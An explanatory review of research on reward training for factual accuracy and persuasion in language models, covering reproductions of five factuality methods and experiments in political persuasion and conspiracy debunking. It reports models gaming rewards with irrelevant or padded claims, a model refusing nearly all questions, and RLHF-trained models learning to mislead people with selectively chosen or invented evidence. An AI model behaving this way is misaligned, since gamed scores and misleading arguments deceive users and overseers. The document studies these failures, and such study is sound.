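Retraining KnowRL gave two extreme outcomes. With the paper's settings and a supervised first stage, the model refused about 0.2% of questions. With the released code's settings, which include a learning rate ten times as high, it refused nearly all of them. It also refused nearly all of them with the paper's settings when the team skipped the supervised stage. A bug in the code also removed the tag that opens the model's reasoning, which left about two fifths of responses with no claims to check. Fixing the bug restored the factuality signal, but the model still refused nearly all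 questions.

FAITH never learned to refuse, although the system classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. This is to be expected from the formula and from the supervised stage, which trains the model to give the correct answer even to questions it supposedly can't answer.

The FactGRPO run used about a tenth of the published training steps and updated a small LoRA adapter instead of all the model's weights. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run provides little evidence about what full training would achieve.

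Part of the discrepancy arose before reinforcement learning, so the shorter reinforcement learning can't explain that part. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported that supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision by 10.9 points on average, and from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies. In the reproduction, fine-tuning on the 3,000 examples they released left biography precision at 35%, the same as for the untrained model. The untrained model's higher starting point suggests that the test prompts or the scoring also differed.

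### Five methods on one model

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), about 490 requests for biographies and about 250 general factual questions. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore the long ones. K was 20 for biographies. In the last two columns, only claims relevant to the request count as supported:

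| Model | TruthfulQA correct | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant | F1, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
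| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two points of the untrained model on TruthfulQA, while FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25. Only two improvements in long answers were statistically significant, and neither matters much.

The first is FAITH's precision on relevant claims. The model trained with it wrote biographies that averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model's averaged 274 words. With K at 20, even a fully supported one-claim answer has an F1 of about 0.10.

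The second is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1 on biographies. The gain is significant with K = 20 but not with K = 23, the value the team would have gotten by including the final FactGRPO run when computing the median number of claims. On the general questions, FactGRPO's F1 was slightly lower than the untrained model's (0.489 against 0.500).

The supervised stage accounts for most of the changes, including the large losses. After supervised training alone, TruthfulQA accuracy was already 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH. Later reinforcement learning or preference training changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points, and no difference was significant. Methods that trained on fresh samples did no better as a group than those that used stored ones. This is only weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, since neither kind of training had much effect here.

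### Rewards for length, format and irrelevant facts

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. The evidence is strongest for FactGRPO's reward, which counts every supported claim, relevant or not. One FactGRPO model responded to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez with a statement that it had no information about him and an explanation that garden designers consider climate and soil. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93. When the request was about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and received a factuality reward of 0.67. Both responses come from a first run that left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it produced similar scores.

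The team found such irrelevant but supported claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and biographies with more of them received higher rewards on average. But the other models that wrote full biographies included them at least as often, in up to 46% of cases. Counting only relevant claims lowered biography precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for FactGRPO, while on the general questions it lowered precision by 12.7 and 15.3 points respectively. The results therefore show that a policy could exploit this reward, but not that this short training run taught FactGRPO to exploit it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide better evidence that training can have this effect. In their longer runs, rewarding precision and detail but not relevance made the answers less relevant.

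FactGRPO requires the model to put its reasoning and answer in marked sections. The trained model followed this format in 83% of biographies but in only 6% of SimpleQA answers and under 1% of TruthfulQA answers, so FactGRPO's own reward would have penalized most of the model's short answers.

FAITH's answers are probably short more because of its training examples than its reward. The reward model can accept an answer that contains only part of the correct one, but the biographies had shrunk to three words before PPO began. KnowRL's reward provides almost no factual signal for long requests, because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and these requests don't include one.

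The team also scored each model's answers with the other models' rewards, leaving out FAITH's one-word answers. Only FactAlign and FactGRPO clearly beat the untrained model on their own rewards, and FactGRPO did so only because the other models failed its format check. If training doesn't raise a reward, the results provide little evidence about what happens when a policy maximizes it.

Irrelevant facts are one of several ways to inflate a precision score. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to repeat themselves or state the obvious could exceed 80% precision without saying anything substantial. Their method keeps only claims that don't entail one another and gives little weight to claims that follow from truisms, such as that the subject is a person. This would catch one of the FactAlign biographies, which gained two supported claims by calling its subject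 a community leader twice. It would miss the fact about soil, which is neither a repeat nor a truism about Suarez, so catching that takes a separate relevance check, which Jiang and colleagues also tried.

### How far the scoring moves the results

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed to extract only verifiable claims, and people found its claims more sensible than those from earlier methods. It does not check whether claims are relevant. SAFE, one of the earlier methods, filters for relevance, but according to Amatya and colleagues, Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that the filter removed too many verifiable claims.

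Amatya and colleagues measured what happens when they change one part of the scoring and leave the answers alone:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision falls 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions |
| Check claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | Biography precision falls about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
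| Replace GPT-4o with another judge, gpt-oss-120b | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |
| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on general questions rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two rows exclude FAITH. Most of these changes are larger than the differences between the untrained model and the methods that write full answers. Repeating the same procedure also adds noise, since two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half the answers.

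Changes in the ranking matter more than a drop that lowers every score equally, which doesn't affect the comparison. The new judge didn't reverse the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH. But checking against Wikipedia moved FactGRPO and FLAME from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and the difference was significant for FactGRPO. The finding that no method helps therefore depends partly on the evidence source. Neither source is clearly right, since Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, which could mean either that its articles leave out a lot or that web search results are easier to match.

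The values of K in the table are medians from different sets of models, so adding a model to a comparison can change every other model's F1. Luo and colleagues use the same kind of F1, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid it because they consider K a "semi-arbitrary constant".

### An audit of 300 claims

Two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They judged whether the retrieved web evidence supported each claim and whether it was relevant to the request. They agreed on whether the evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases, and VeriScore gave the same verdict as they did in 84% of those.

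VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of supported claims. Where the annotators agreed, it was correct on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision figures are probably too low. If those rates applied to all the untrained model's biographies, their precision would be about 57% instead of 35%, and VeriScore would be rejecting about 40% of the supported claims while accepting only about 2% of the unsupported ones. These estimates are rough because the audit mixed claims from six models and deliberately included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

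The relevance labels were less reliable in the same way. The annotators agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drops in precision after filtering are therefore upper limits, and the 36% figure for FactGRPO's biographies may also be too high.

The audit didn't test the search, because the annotators had to rely on the evidence it had retrieved.

### What the original teams could answer

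The shared test trained small adapters on one model with 8 billion parameters, and used less training than the original papers. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Larger models, longer training or updating all the weights might give different results.

Some of the original teams could also raise more specific objections. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME around the idea that a model should learn factual answers from its own output, but in the shared test, FLAME's supervised examples for factual questions came from the older Llama 2.

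Ren and colleagues could say that KnowRL is meant to teach a model when to refuse, and that replacing wrong answers with refusals helps users even if the number of correct answers stays the same. The shared test left few wrong answers to replace, because the untrained Llama already declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, while their DeepSeek model had declined only 20%. But the released model also lost most of its few correct answers, and the high initial refusal rate doesn't excuse that.

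Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so one-word biographies are weak evidence of whether FAITH works as intended. Amatya and colleagues reply that the paper presents FAITH as a general method for factuality. The loss on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss because those questions are short too, although many need at least a sentence to answer.

A reproduction with a tenth of the training can't refute FactGRPO's published result, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would still have to explain why the supervised stage gave no gain. They acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have fitted the model to the metric's quirks.

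Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released materials, but only the FAITH team had replied by the time the reproduction study was published. The FAITH team sent the training data for the retrieval stage too late for the experiments, and confirmed that the settings for the Llama 3 version of that stage were lost. None of the five teams appears to have published a response by early December 2026.

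## When persuasion is the training target

Wang and colleagues expected F2RL's accurate replies to be more persuasive, but they didn't measure persuasion. Other researchers have instead rewarded text for changing minds or winning approval, then checked how this affected its accuracy.

### Choosing the reply that changes minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group.

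The team built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw the one the reward model predicted would move their opinion most.

Picking the best of 12 replies never changes the persuading model's weights, so it isn't reinforcement learning. It also limits how far the output can drift, because it can make a reply at most 12 times as likely. A reply that the model would write once in 1,000 tries therefore reaches the participant at most 1.2% of the time. PPO has no such fixed limit over a whole run, so a policy trained on the same reward could drift much further.

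Even this mild selection raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The 8-billion-parameter model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive text produced 73% more attitude change, but its baseline was a model trained only on conspiracy material.

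### More claims, and more false ones

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counts as accurate here. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to lower that share:

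| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: reward model picks the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama: fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 405B: instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The persuasion reward itself reduced accuracy only slightly. The large drop was between two versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how their training differed, so the drop can't be attributed to a reward for persuasion.

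The pattern probably arises because persuasive models make more claims. The most effective of eight prompts was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With this prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

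Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training. These contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average conversation. That is roughly 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9. The preference training in FLAME also added both true and false claims.

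The false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion. Once the team controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling the model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either. If falsehoods are only a byproduct, a designer could penalize them without losing much persuasive effect, but the team didn't test such a penalty.

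### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the weights of 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, training them to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

El and Zou simulated the audience with GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts by the same model and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods other than PPO. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the text that more characters picked and discards the other. "Text feedback" does the same and also trains the model to predict what the characters said about the two texts.

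The table shows results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. The other columns give the share of texts in which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found a problem:

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
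| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou call the added numbers disinformation, but their test measures faithfulness, since a number missing from the source may still be true. Some of the numbers were clearly unfaithful, such as one post's claim that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

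The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The run with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

The trade-off isn't universal, since Llama's social media posts became more popular while adding fewer numbers of their own. It also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but added numbers in campaign speeches didn't. In social media posts, added numbers fell for three of the four trained models.

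Only one test used real people. They compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalize invented details, which their simulated audience could rarely do.

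Simulated audiences can also provide the reward during training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama to persuade a larger one. The paper reports that the gains carried over to two other models playing the reader, but that doesn't show that they would carry over to people.

### A reward model that never saw the story

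*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used PPO and tested the results on people. In the main task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was correct.

Training hardly improved the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. With a reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a general preference model, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models selected evidence misleadingly or invented it. In a programming task that rewarded passing the two simplest tests, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

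Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training practice, but researchers who later examined the code found that the software cut each story to 482 tokens during training, usually too few to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The policy and the reward model therefore usually lacked the information to determine which answer was right, and the main way to increase the reward was to produce a better-sounding argument. When the researchers repeated the training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

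The reviewers then corrected the experiment that used the general preference model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could process them, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy rose together, so the corrected experiment didn't support the original claim. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but training no longer reduced it. The missing text may therefore not fully explain the original result.

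The reviewers didn't repeat the human tests or retrain the models for the other two experiments, though they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. The reviewers accept that training for approval can teach a model to mislead, but they dispute that this experiment shows how much it happens in standard training.

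The human results still show the effect a reward can have when it depends only on the argument. MisinfoCorrect's evidence classifier has a similar weakness, because it can't verify the reasons a reply gives.

### Stock replies and a misleading score

Rewards can also make text formulaic. F2RL's replies became slightly more alike, and replies to misinformation can score almost perfectly on politeness while relying on stock phrases. In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) designed the reward to discourage this when training RebuttalAgent, a model that answers reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers.

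RebuttalAgent first analyses the reviewer's attitude and concerns, then plans a strategy, and then writes a reply based on passages from the paper. After supervised fine-tuning on about 70,000 examples, GRPO trains it with the reward

R = w₁ · format + w₂ · reasoning + w₃ · response + w₄ · diversity

A program checks the format, and the fine-tuned model itself assigns the other scores. The response score covers persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence. For the diversity score, the model compares the reply with a set of template replies and scores it higher the less it resembles them. This discourages known templates, but a policy could still converge on a new one.

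He, Lyu and Fung say they added the diversity term to prevent generic replies and reward hacking. Their main ablations remove each of the other three terms but not this one, so these tests don't show whether the replies would have become formulaic without it.

Their results do contain a likely case of reward hacking. The team trained a separate evaluator, Rebuttal-RM, to imitate human scores and used it to test all the systems. They also tried it as the reward. People with reviewing experience then rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them. All scores are out of 10:

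| Source of the reward | Rebuttal-RM score | Human score, average | Human score, persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen3-8B) | 7.96 | 8.50 | 8.12 |
| The model's own judgments | 9.42 | 9.57 | 9.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.35 | 9.59 | 9.28 |
| Rebuttal-RM | 9.45 | 8.96 | 8.84 |

Of the three trained models, the one that used Rebuttal-RM as its reward got the lowest score from people but the highest from Rebuttal-RM, so it would have been chosen if only the automatic scores had been considered.

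The human ratings cover attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, but not factual accuracy. To keep the model from inventing results, He and colleagues left out comments that asked for new experiments. The raters judged how persuasive a reply was, not whether it changed their minds about a paper.

### How far accurate facts persuade

A text can be both true and persuasive. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory and their evidence for it, and the model argued against it for three rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them but no special training.

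On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The first group's beliefs hadn't significantly rebounded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

This record is much better than that of the political persuaders, probably in part because a model arguing against a false theory has plenty of true facts to use, while a model told to defend an assigned political position may not have enough.

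Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then tested which parts of the dialogue mattered, with 2,193 new participants and one change at a time:

| Experiment | Version | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
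| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One written message | 11.8 |
| Second | Dialogue on an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence cut the effect by about two thirds. The version without evidence also lost its reasoning and its references to sources, and used more stories and emotional appeals, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing facts alone. The other changes in the first experiment made no detectable difference, though the groups were too small to reveal any but a large difference. Still, a model told only to inform did about as well as one told to persuade. When the facts favour its position, a generator may not need a persuasion reward.

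The results for shorter replies also raise doubts about rewarding the number of claims. In the political experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The shorter replies contained about 8.5 fewer claims per conversation, so at that rate they would have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. Instead, they were 2.7 points more persuasive after adjustment for starting beliefs, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. Choosing facts that answer the person's own reasons may matter more than supplying many facts. The comparison is rough because the two teams studied different beliefs and counted claims differently.

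Most systems trained for factuality write a single text, so the result for one message is especially relevant. A single message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, compared with about two thirds to 70% in the political experiments.

However, true claims have no guaranteed advantage over false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at this. An accuracy requirement therefore weakens arguments for false conclusions, and the debunking experiments suggest that it can leave arguments for true ones strong.

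The evidence on counterspeech is thinner. The author of a hateful post usually hasn't agreed to a discussion, unlike someone who explains a belief in a paid survey. Cima and colleagues report mixed results for tailored replies, which don't settle whether adding evidence to counterspeech changes its readers' minds.

### Training for truth and persuasion together

No published study appears to have trained a model on factuality and persuasiveness together and then measured both in people. F2RL comes fairly close, but it had raters judge the quality of the replies and didn't measure whether the replies changed readers' minds. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinion change and accuracy, but their reward model selected only for opinion change.

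Their set-up would allow a simple test in which, at each turn, a checker discards every candidate reply that contains a false claim and the reward model chooses the most persuasive of the rest. Suppose the checker rejects six of the 12 candidates, false replies are no more persuasive than true ones, and the predicted effects follow a bell curve. The best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six is 1.27 above it. The filter would then keep about 78% of the gain from selection, or 1.8 of the 2.3 points on the Llama models.

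The loss would be larger if false replies were more persuasive, as they may be when the truth doesn't support the assigned position. If the checker misses the most plausible false replies, they remain among the candidates, and the persuasion score may favour them.
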